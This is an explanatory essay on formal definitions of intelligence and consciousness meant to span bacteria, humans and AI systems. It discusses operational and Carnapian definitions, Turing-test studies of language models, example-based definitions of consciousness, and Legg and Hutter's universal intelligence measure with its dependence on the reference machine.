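# Formal definitions of intelligence and consciousness that cover single cells, humans and machines

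## What a definition of intelligence or consciousness has to do

In ordinary speech, intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Consciousness is harder to put into words. People use the term for being awake, for being aware of something, and for having experiences at all, such as a pain or the smell of coffee. Psychologists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried for more than a century to define both words exactly enough for science, but they have not settled on any definitions. This does more harm when the case in dispute is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a fly, or a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system trained to predict text and then adapted to converse and carry out tasks, than when it is a human being.

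### Intelligence, cognition and the senses of "conscious"

Intelligence and consciousness are hard to define partly because people confuse related terms. Cognition is how a living thing or a machine handles information, which includes sensing, remembering, learning and deciding. Intelligence usually means how well the system does these things, so a forgetful person has cognition just as a chess champion does.

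In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) called consciousness a mongrel concept, because the one word is used for several different things, much as Aristotle used "velocity" sometimes for average and sometimes for instantaneous speed. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech (Block gives speech the least weight, because he wants chimpanzees to qualify). Self-awareness is having a concept of oneself and being able to think with it. One possible test is to paint a coloured spot on the forehead of an anaesthetised chimpanzee and watch whether it tries to wipe the spot off when it wakes and sees its reflection. Chimpanzees between seven and fifteen years old usually do, monkeys do not, and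 human babies do nothing similar until the second half of their second year. Block adds that nobody should conclude from this that monkeys or dogs feel no pain.

A system could, without contradiction, be intelligent and have no experiences. Block illustrates this with blindsight, in which damage to the primary visual cortex leaves a person blind in part of the visual field, though some patients can still guess reliably whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal. He imagines a patient who learns to prompt those guesses himself, so that he knows which way the line runs without any visual experience of it. The patient could reason from this knowledge and act on it, so it would be access-conscious without being phenomenally conscious. Extending the case to a whole mind gives a robot that computes everything a person computes and feels nothing. Block also imagines the reverse, an animal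 that has lost its centres for reasoning to brain damage but still has feelings. On any test of intelligence that looks only at performance, the robot would match the person and the animal would do very badly.

These are thought experiments, and Block knows of no actual case of access without experience. The imaginary condition he calls "superblindsight" apparently does not exist, and real blindsight is always much worse than sight. In *Availability*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1997) takes our ability to imagine access without experience, or experience without access, as a sign that the concepts differ. The two may still always occur together in nature. That would be a discovery, but anyone who had already included consciousness in the definition of intelligence could not make it.

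### Four ways to define a word

A dictionary definition records how people use a word. The American Heritage Dictionary defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge". This helps a reader who doesn't know the word, but it is little help in deciding whether a bacterium is intelligent, because whether a bacterium has knowledge is just as unclear.

A definition by example points to some cases and relies on the reader to recognize others, as in the American judge Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it". Block uses this method for phenomenal consciousness because he sees no way to define it without circularity.

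An operational definition defines a word by the procedure people use to measure what it names. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the classic statement of this idea in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). He had a practical reason to care about measurement, because he produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down and he had to invent new measures, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts. His main example is length, which people measure by laying a rod against an object repeatedly, end to end, and counting how many times it fits. For Bridgman, the concept of length is just that set of operations. If an object moves too fast for anyone to board it with a rod, the physicist needs other operations and so, strictly, has another concept, which ought to have its own name. Bridgman allowed physicists to keep the old name provided that both procedures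 give the same numbers wherever both are possible.

The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this a narrow definition and a starting point, to be used until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. He argued that each part of a test battery draws on a special ability, such as arithmetic, and on a factor common to all the parts. Because the special abilities are unrelated, they should cancel out when the tester adds up the scores, leaving the common factor. Boring compared that factor to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time.

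The method is hard to apply outside the human species, as Boring foresaw. Experimenters were putting animals through mazes and puzzle boxes, and he refused to call this a test of intelligence until somebody showed that such performances correlate with the common factor, but nobody can give a rat the human tests. In Bridgman's terms, the maze and the written test are two sets of operations that don't overlap, so they define two concepts with the same name. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) had made much the same point in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, a magazine article attacking the army's intelligence tests. He wrote that people have learned to isolate length and weight in soldiers, bricks and chlorine molecules alike, but that an intelligence test is not a measure of that kind.

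A definition can also measure the wrong thing exactly. Block recalls an article that defined the quality of a scientific paper as the number of references to it. *Defining intelligence* (1983), a note from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, doubts that defining the word helps AI research much. It points out that physicists do not try to define the charmed quark operationally, because what an experimenter can measure need not be what is fundamental. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard operationalism as extreme and outmoded. It may be outmoded as a theory of meaning, but people still follow it in practice when they equate a benchmark score with intelligence.

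Explication is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's name for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that does most of the same work. Carnap developed the method for the word "probability", and Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, has recently applied it to intelligence, following an earlier attempt by the AI researcher Pei Wang. On Carnap's view it makes no good sense to ask whether an explication is right. One can ask whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than a rival, and he gave four criteria for that:

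- **Similarity.** The new concept should apply in most cases where people have used the old one, though considerable differences are permissible.
- **Exactness.** The rules for its use should be precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should help scientists to state many general laws.
- **Simplicity.** It should be as simple as the other three criteria permit. This one mostly breaks ties.

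Carnap's example is the word "fish", which in everyday use once covered roughly any animal that lives in the sea, including whales, dolphins and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap calls *piscis*, that excludes the mammals. *Piscis* fits the old usage less well, but zoologists can make many more true generalizations with it. So a definition of intelligence may contradict common usage about some creature or machine, provided it is fruitful in the same way.

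Carnap held that quantitative concepts such as temperature tend to be more fruitful than comparative ones ("warmer"), which in turn tend to be more fruitful than simple classes ("warm" or "not warm"). But he warned that psychologists had sometimes used a test to define a quantity exactly, then abandoned it because no laws connected it with anything else. He also concluded that people had used "probability" for two different concepts, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and that no broader concept covered both. Block similarly complains that "consciousness" is used for different concepts, and "intelligence" may have the same problem.

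### Seventy-one definitions

Explication has to start from what people already mean by a term. For intelligence, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers.

Published definitions of intelligence differ in substance. Lewis Terman defined it as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which excludes flies. The World Book Encyclopedia's definition, the ability to adapt to the environment, is broad enough to include bacteria. Arthur Jensen treats intelligence as one general factor that runs through all performance, while Anne Anastasi treats it as a composite of the abilities a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture. James Drever required that an animal or person be at least dimly aware that its behaviour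 bears on some objective, so his definition makes some consciousness necessary for intelligence.

Legg and Hutter find three features that recur in definitions of intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combine these into one definition, meant to apply to any system: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They leave out learning and understanding because they argue that an agent needs both to succeed in so many environments.

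The definitions do overlap, but unevenly. The word "environment" occurs in 10 of the 18 definitions by AI researchers (including their own), in 6 of the 35 by psychologists, and in 4 of the 18 collective ones. Some of the others use "situations" or "circumstances" to mean much the same thing. Many list mental operations, such as memory, judgement and reasoning, without mentioning surroundings. The summary sentence is therefore already an explication, and it favours the vocabulary of AI researchers. Specialists have not reached a consensus either. In a 2018 survey that Chen cites, Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis offered respondents nine definitions, and 56 per cent agreed with the most popular one, Wang's.

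### Chen's six verdicts and his own proposal

Chen's aim is a definition that allows fair comparison between humans and AI agents. He runs six candidates through Carnap's criteria.

| Intelligence as | What Chen credits | Main fault he finds |
|---|---|---|
| IQ test score | Testable, with a long record of use on people | Leaves out animals, infants and anyone unable to sit the test; an AI system's score may reflect its training data |
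| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how AI researchers use benchmarks | "Complex" has no fixed meaning even from one person to the next |
| Maximising reward | Simple | Outside rewards favour greedy agents; nobody can compare a person's inner rewards with a machine's |
| Adapting to environments | Broad support among experts | Too wide: bacteria and viruses would qualify |
| Learning efficiency | Favours good design over sheer quantity of data | Makes children more intelligent than adults; on Chen's reading, assumes unlimited data and computing |
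| Predicting accurately | Testable and simple | A weather-forecasting system would qualify; nothing links the prediction to action |

Chen's replacement, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, builds on the last row. It defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. Prediction comes in two forms. Spontaneous prediction is running through actions and their likely results without an outside trigger, and revising the odds as new information arrives. Reactive prediction is fast pattern recognition, which a person uses to dodge a truck. Chen adds "gainability", the ability to think of possible actions and judge how good the resulting states would be. He suggests testing all this in simulated worlds. For example, a person and a laundry robot would each say when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, and the examiner would check the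 forecasts and then how wet the clothes are.

The proposal fixes the weather-forecast problem but is less exact, because somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit. Chen concedes that observers may disagree over whether an animal gains by licking its wound, and replies that the everyday concept is also partly subjective. This reply defends the definition's similarity to the everyday concept at the expense of its exactness. Chen concludes that current AI agents are not intelligent because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability, but he supports this only by argument; no agent has taken the laundry test. The conclusion is also debatable on his own terms, since an agent that plans a programming task, runs the code and changes the plan after an error is doing something close to what he calls spontaneous prediction. He leaves animals, and the relation of intelligence to consciousness,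 for later work.

Chen counts it against the adaptation definition that bacteria would meet it, because people do not usually call bacteria intelligent. But people also used to call whales fish, and Carnap's example suggests asking instead whether a concept that groups bacteria with people supports any general laws. Chen does not pursue that question.

### The range requirement

The range requirement is that a single definition must give usable results from single cells to humans and machines. A usable result can be "no" or a very small number.

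A definition that covers only humans rules out everything else without argument. A bacterium and a two-year-old would both score zero on a written test, but that wouldn't show that either lacks intelligence. A definition can also be too loose to distinguish anything. If intelligence were simply acting to achieve a goal, a thermostat would have some, because it registers the temperature and switches the heating on to reach a target. Definitions of consciousness can have the same problem. If being conscious meant monitoring one's own internal states, ordinary laptops would qualify, as the philosopher Georges Rey noted, yet nobody thinks they are conscious. Rey concluded that the concept of consciousness is incoherent. Block argues instead that this reasoning substitutes one sense of the word for another, and that a laptop may have "internal scanning consciousness" and still lack experience.

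A definition can be checked against anchor cases, which are systems whose status is widely agreed. The two firm ones are a healthy, awake adult human, who is intelligent and conscious, and a thermostat, which is neither, or so nearly neither that the difference should not matter. There is less agreement about three other cases. A bacterium or an amoeba senses and responds without a nervous system, a fly has a small brain, and an LLM handles language but has no metabolism or evolutionary history. A definition need not give a particular answer for these three, but it should give some answer, for a reason other than how closely they resemble people.

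A definition that wrongly excludes a system could let people hurt something that feels, or leave a capable system unsupervised because they took it for a tool. If the definition includes too much, people could give care and legal protection to things that feel nothing, and give work to systems that cannot do it.

Five questions, then, apply to every definition:

1. Is it exact? Two people who apply it to the same system should get the same result.
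2. Can anyone compute it from observation? A formula can be perfectly exact and still call for measurements or calculations that nobody can carry out.
3. Does it get the anchor cases right, the human and the thermostat above all?
4. Does it avoid human-specific tasks? Language, school subjects and hands are the usual ways in which such tasks creep back.
5. Could evidence show it wrong? A bare definition is neither true nor false, as Carnap held. What evidence can overturn is the claim that comes with it, that the measured quantity follows the thing people were asking about. For intelligence one can at least look at what else the system manages to do. For phenomenal consciousness outside humans, nobody has an agreed way to check.

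## Judging by recognition

People who call a dog clever or a chatbot conscious judge by what it does and rarely have a definition in mind. The best-known statement of this approach is Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it." Its legal history is useful here because American judges had to apply it to one case after another and recorded what went wrong.

### A film in Ohio

An Ohio court convicted Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager, of possessing and exhibiting an obscene film, *Les Amants*. The state objected almost entirely to one love scene. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), but no opinion had a majority. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for himself, concluded that the Constitution allows states to punish only hard-core pornography. He declined to define that term and doubted that he could ever do so intelligibly, but he wrote that he knew it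 when he saw it and that this film was not it.

In the same case, Chief Justice Earl Warren asked who could define "hard-core pornography" any more clearly than "obscenity". Justice John Marshall Harlan admitted that the outcome depends on how the material happens to strike jurors, judges and finally a majority of the Supreme Court. People had reacted differently to *Les Amants*, which at least two nationally known critics had put among the best films of its year.

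Stewart's phrase never became the legal test, but for some years the Court worked in much the same spirit. It overturned convictions whenever at least five justices, each applying a separate standard, found the material protected. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973) counted 31 cases decided in this way and complained that the practice had turned the justices into a board of censorship for fifty states. It gave juries three questions instead:

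1. Would the average person, applying contemporary community standards, find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient (shameful or morbid) interest in sex?
2. Does it show or describe, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines?
3. Does the work as a whole lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value?

Only the second question gives jurors a list to check against the film, and they still have to decide what is patently offensive. The Court also let jurors apply their own community's standards rather than national ones. In *Miller*, over a dissent that Stewart joined, the Court therefore still relied on jurors to recognize obscenity, but told them what to look for and whose reaction counts.

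Obscenity law can arguably rely on community standards, because it is largely about what a community finds offensive. But whether a fly feels pain does not depend on what people think, so a definition of consciousness based on community standards would measure the community's opinions rather than consciousness.

### Turing's imitation game

AI researchers have often judged in Stewart's way. Bridewell and Isaac, in *Computational Modeling and Consciousness*, write that "Stewartian convictions" drive progress in the field. Researchers once treated chess and theorem-proving as hallmarks of intelligence, but decided that neither was sufficient evidence of it once computers managed both by mechanical search. Bridewell and Isaac find the same pattern in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a Microsoft Research report on the language model GPT-4. On their reading, the report starts from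 a loose definition, examines the model by what it calls a "subjective and informal approach", and then adds requirements that GPT-4 does not meet. They grant that this habit gives engineers better targets. It is a much weaker way to decide whether a system is intelligent, because judges who may change the standard after seeing the result can't be shown to be wrong.

Alan Turing had already tried to make this kind of judgement more rigorous in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" by studying how people ordinarily use the words, because that would turn the question into an opinion poll. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether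 the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. As *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out, the often-quoted pass mark of five minutes' questioning and a 70 per cent chance of correct identification was Turing's prediction about machines around the year 2000, not his criterion.

The game turns recognition into a procedure. It hides looks and voice, gives the interrogator a real person for comparison, and counts the interrogator's errors over many rounds. Unlike Stewart, the interrogator can be wrong, but only about which player is which, and the organizer knows when. Treating a machine's success as a sign of intelligence requires a further assumption, and the recent results cast considerable doubt on it.

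In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public Turing test online. GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent for the human participants. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a person's statements back into questions, passed in 22 per cent, slightly more often than GPT-3.5, a far more capable system, which passed in 20 per cent.

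Jones and Bergen (2025) then returned to the three-party format in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Interrogators held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the human. The study tested four systems on two separate groups of people over 1,023 games. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and in 36 per cent without the persona.

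The gap between 36 and 73 per cent is the most informative result in the study, because both figures belong to the same model, with the same knowledge and ability to reason. Only the instructions changed, and they affected how the model came across. Interrogators often gave little more than a gut feeling as their reason. Jones and Bergen, whose study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, treat the game as a test of humanlikeness rather than of intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says that with the right prompts the models can show the same tone, directness, humour and fallibility as people, though a test of intelligence should not require fallibility.

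### When the machine has learned the cues

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a language model to do worse in Finnish because models have seen much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. They recruited 36 people through a Finnish university, and each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers asked the model to write its own instructions, and it wrote a prompt for a young Finnish adult who aimed to be credible as an ordinary person rather than to appear intelligent or helpful. The instructions included using incomplete sentences, forgetting details, occasionally giving evasive answers, and not understanding everything too quickly.

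At the end 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers had decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges did no better than chance. That rule is lenient with so few games, because a modest ability to spot the machine could easily go undetected. The judges' written reasons are better evidence. In 23 exchanges a judge cited colloquial language, always as a mark of the human. Two of those judgements were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided.

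In earlier experiments of this kind, people tried to pass as members of a group they did not belong to. Language was the most reliable clue to who was pretending, because outsiders rarely get the slang right. Only someone who had spent years among Finns could talk like one, but a language model can learn to do so from text that such people wrote. It can learn to talk about pain, doubt or loneliness in the same way, so this kind of talk is evidence of a human life, or of a mind, only as long as nothing else is likely to produce it.

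Some judges did better than this. Finnish judges who relied on a respondent's memories, tastes and feelings were right more often than wrong, though they ended up less confident. Segersven and Henttonen describe a test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. Hearing speech also seems to help. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, human judges classified about 73 per cent correctly. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45 per cent, and several labelled most dialogues as human whatever they heard.

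Knowing a person well may not help much in telling them from an imitation, although the evidence is thin. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate one member of their team from ten years of private messages, and that person's friends and colleagues acted as judges. The judges preferred the system to a friend doing the same impersonation in 7 of 10 rounds and the real person to the system in 13 of 20, but neither result differs reliably from chance.

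Judges can presumably improve. In the 2023 test, people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at detecting the models. But judges learn from mistakes only if somebody can point them out. The organizer of a Turing test can do that because they know who is human. Nobody can tell a judge of consciousness that a verdict was wrong, so practice may make that judge more confident but no more accurate.

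People give these verdicts anyway. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 US residents and found that a majority allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT has experiences. Frequent users allowed more. That majority can include people who think the idea very unlikely, and the survey is already old for such a fast-changing technology. It shows that fluent conversation is enough to raise the question for ordinary people. It doesn't show whether ChatGPT feels anything, which was Turing's objection to polls.

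### Agreement on easy cases, division on strange ones

Recognition works well on clear cases such as the thermostat, but nobody needs a definition for those. People start to disagree when a system has some of the usual signs of intelligence or consciousness and lacks others, because they learned the words from examples in which the signs appeared together.

The argument over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability, is an example of this. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, some commentators declared that AGI had arrived, citing results such as a near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in one of two test set-ups. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzles, said in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic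 of language models, disputed the claim, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026). Four San Diego scholars from different disciplines had earlier concluded that the language models of the time already counted as AGI "by reasonable standards", according to Johnson, writing for the University of California.

Better measurements of Astra would not by themselves end this argument, because the people in it mean different things by the word. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collects some of these meanings. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed measuring the share of human jobs that a machine can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar would test whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple's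 co-founder Steve Wozniak would test whether it can go into an ordinary American home and make a cup of coffee. A program with no body fails Wozniak's test however well it does at puzzles, but it might still pass Suleyman and Bhaskar's.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no definition of AGI can be neutral. Calling a system "intelligent" both describes and praises it, so anyone who defines the word is also deciding which abilities matter. That seems right about the choice of definition, but some later questions are still factual. Once a speaker has named Wozniak's test, for example, whether the machine made the coffee is a question of fact. The disputants could have checked much of what they disagreed about in September if they had said which test they had in mind, rather than relying on "I know it when I see it."

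### What an onlooker cannot see

A bacterium cannot play Turing's game, and neither can a chimpanzee or any other nonhuman animal. They would all score zero, while ELIZA, a program that matches keywords and understands nothing, convinced about a fifth of its judges in 2023. Turing saw part of this problem. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he thought this a strong objection. He replied that it need not worry anybody if a machine does play the game well. Turing meant success to count in a machine's favour, but failure proves nothing, so the game cannot be used to judge a cell, which would always fail.

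Observers are still biased when they judge a creature by watching it instead of talking with it. *Timescale bias in the attribution of mind* (Carey Morewedge, Jesse Preston and Daniel Wegner, 2007) reports four studies in which people credited animals, robots and animated figures with more of a mind when these moved at about human speed than when they moved faster or slower. Cells are at a greater disadvantage, because nobody can see a bacterium without a microscope and much of what any cell does is chemical and involves no movement that an onlooker could follow. An untrained observer will therefore rate cells low whatever they are capable of. This doesn't show that cells are intelligent, but it makes the low rating poor evidence against their intelligence.

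### Defining consciousness by example

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a good case for using recognition only to fix what the word "consciousness" refers to. He argues that the two more respectable kinds of definition are unavailable. One kind breaks a concept into simpler parts, as when a dictionary defines "triangle" as a closed plane figure with three sides. Consciousness seems to have no simpler parts, and "qualia" and "stream of experience" are only synonyms for it. The other kind names a function, as when a heart is defined as the organ that pumps blood. Defining consciousness this way would require knowing what it does, but researchers disagree about that, and a definition that included one theory's answer would assume that the theory is right.

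The remaining way to define consciousness is by examples and counterexamples. Schwitzgebel's positive examples include inner speech, visual imagery, felt emotions, dreams, hallucinations and vivid sensations. His negative examples include immune responses, early visual processing, the growth of the insulating sheath around nerve fibres, and whatever goes on in dreamless sleep. "Consciousness" then means the property that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. He hopes that one such property is so obvious that everyone who reads the lists will pick it.

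Unlike Stewart, who used recognition to decide a disputed case, Schwitzgebel uses it only where there is no dispute and deliberately keeps contested cases off both lists. One contested case is the hum of a refrigerator that nobody is attending to. Some researchers think people experience it faintly all the time and others think they don't experience it at all, so putting it on either list would beg the question. Under this definition, both sides can still look for evidence and at least be confident that they are arguing about the same thing.

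The method's weakness is that a list can fit more than one property. In Schwitzgebel's example, a learner who is given only birds, fish and stones as counterexamples to "rabbit" cannot tell whether the word means rabbits or mammals in general. The lists for consciousness have a similar gap. Every positive example comes from human life and is the sort of thing an adult with a large brain can report, so the lists fit both "experience" and "experience of the human kind". The two meanings can give different answers for single cells and machines, which the range requirement covers.

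The lists of positive and negative examples don't settle whether a single cell is conscious. The immune system is a negative example, but this means only that a person feels nothing when one of their white blood cells chases a bacterium, much as an amoeba would. Whether the white blood cell feels anything is a separate question, which no human experience could answer. Schwitzgebel has remarked in passing that mushrooms and bacteria seem to be alive without being conscious. Many people would agree, but that judgement comes from ordinary intuition, not from his definition.

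The definition makes it intelligible to ask whether a language model is conscious, but it doesn't answer the question. Its positive list includes inner speech, meaning the experience of talking silently to oneself. A model can produce pages of text that read like inner speech, which may make it seem conscious, but the text could exist without the experience. The definition also doesn't rule the model out for lacking a body or neurons. Because it leaves the question open, the definition fails the range requirement, but it avoids presenting a guess as a result.

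There is less reason to rely on examples alone for intelligence than for consciousness. Most people who have tried to define intelligence agree that it depends on what a system achieves, so a functional definition relies less on a disputed theory. Once we specify what counts as achievement and in which environments, we can calculate intelligence instead of relying on a judge to recognize it.

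## Intelligence as reward earned across all computable environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's one-sentence summary equates intelligence with how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. This summary leaves open what a goal is, which environments count, and how much each one counts, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines all three mathematically. The definition assigns a single number, called universal intelligence and written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), to any system that receives signals and sends signals back.

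### Building the measure

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

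The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. A program or a person pressing buttons can be an agent in this sense. The environment, μ, is a similar rule for observations and rewards. The idea of a reward signal comes from animal training, where a trainer who can't explain a task to a cat feeds it when it does the right thing.

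The next step is to score the agent in one environment. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900, so the ranking depends on how many rounds are counted. AI researchers usually handle this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate. At 5 per cent a round, though, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks require planning further ahead than that. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments where the total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is then the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, averaged over all the ways the interaction might go.

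The measure covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those with chance events. There are infinitely many of these, so a plain average is impossible and some have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter set the weights by Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program for environment μ. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A long irregular string usually has high complexity, because hardly any such string has a program much shorter than itself. (The K that stands for search efficiency is a different quantity, the logarithm of how much cheaper a system's search is than blind search.)

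An environment gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. Universal intelligence is the weighted sum over all the environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The weights add up to no more than 1, so Υ always lies between 0 and 1.

### Why simple environments count for more

The weights follow Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. IQ tests depend on it too. When a test item shows the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Because Υ gives simple environments more weight, an agent that tries simple explanations first tends to score well.

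Such an agent can still lose in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". He hands over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Averaging over many environments reduces the effect of such luck, since a rule with a special exception generally takes a longer program than the same rule without it, and longer programs get less weight in the average.

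A complex environment can be very easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because they want to reward agents for having sensible expectations about an unknown world.

### From a random agent to AIXI

"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" checks its formula against agents simple enough to reason about. An agent that acts at random scores low, but above zero, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. It ranks below a basic learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten. A learner that remembers two rounds instead of one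 does better, since it can discover that alternating between "up" and "down" earns the reward. One that also plans two rewards ahead does better still, because it will climb a playground slide for no reward to earn more on the way down.

Υ depends only on how well an agent performs, so how it works inside makes no difference. A machine that looked up every action in a huge table would count as highly intelligent if it performed well, and Legg and Hutter accept this. They treat consciousness the same way, as something that matters to the measure only if it affects performance. Block's unfeeling robot would therefore get the same score as a person.

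AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, has the highest possible Υ because it maximises the same sum that defines Υ. Before each action, it considers every computable environment, weighting each by 2^(−K) and by how well it fits the history so far. It then calculates the expected reward from every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one. No computer can run AIXI, since it requires K for infinitely many environments.

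AIXI has the highest average score, but other agents can do better in particular environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with knowledge of our environment do better on Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. Ordinary self-driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

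A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's formula measures all lengths on one reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A toy example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of machine can matter. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents. One agent, a gradient-follower, always moves in the direction of rising reward, much as a bacterium swims towards sugar. The other, a general learner, starts slowly but can learn other kinds of rule.

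| Environment | K(μ) in bits | Weight | Gradient-follower's V | General learner's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reward rises steadily in one direction | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B: a barrier blocks the direct route | 4 | 1/16 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C: reward depends on remembering a signal | 7 | 1/128 | 0 | 0.9 |

The gradient-follower's total is 0.9/4 + 0.3/16 + 0, or about 0.244. The general learner's is 0.6/4 + 0.9/16 + 0.9/128, or about 0.213. The gradient-follower scores higher overall even though it does worse in B and C, because A has four times the weight of B and 32 times the weight of C.

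Suppose another reference machine has a built-in command for barriers and none for slopes, so that A takes 4 bits and B takes 2. The gradient-follower's total falls to about 0.131 and the general learner's rises to about 0.270. The ranking reverses, although both agents behave exactly as before.

Switching reference machines can greatly change an environment's weight in Υ, even though a theorem limits the change in K to a constant number of bits. The limit holds because any reference machine can simulate any other with a fixed translation program. This is good enough for predicting a long sequence, since the switch adds only a fixed number of errors. But Υ has K in the exponent, so a difference of 2 bits changes a weight by a factor of 4, and a difference of 10 bits changes it by a factor of about 1,000.

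*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much harm a bad choice of reference machine can do. Hutter is also one of the measure's inventors. The paper takes any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and chooses a reference machine that gives one environment far more weight than all the others together. This environment behaves like the usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure. An AIXI built on this machine follows the policy unless it already expects almost no reward from it, so it never discovers that departing would not have ended its rewards. In a task of predicting bits, it could stick to a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random.

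An AIXI built on a bad reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the ordinary intelligence measure. An ordinary AIXI can score close to zero if the measure gives most of its weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first move. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of reference machine.

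Nobody has managed to say what makes a machine natural, so it is hard to rule out Leike and Hutter's machines, even though they agree that these are unnatural. Markus Müller tried to define naturalness with a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, but found that no such distribution exists. Requiring a short translation from some agreed machine still leaves the choice of that machine open.

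A more modest reply is to pick a simple machine, publish the choice and check whether the ranking survives small changes to it. This seems reasonable for agents that are far apart in ability, but less convincing for a close contest like the one in the table, where a small change of machine changes the winner. Any report of a Υ score would therefore have to name the machine used.

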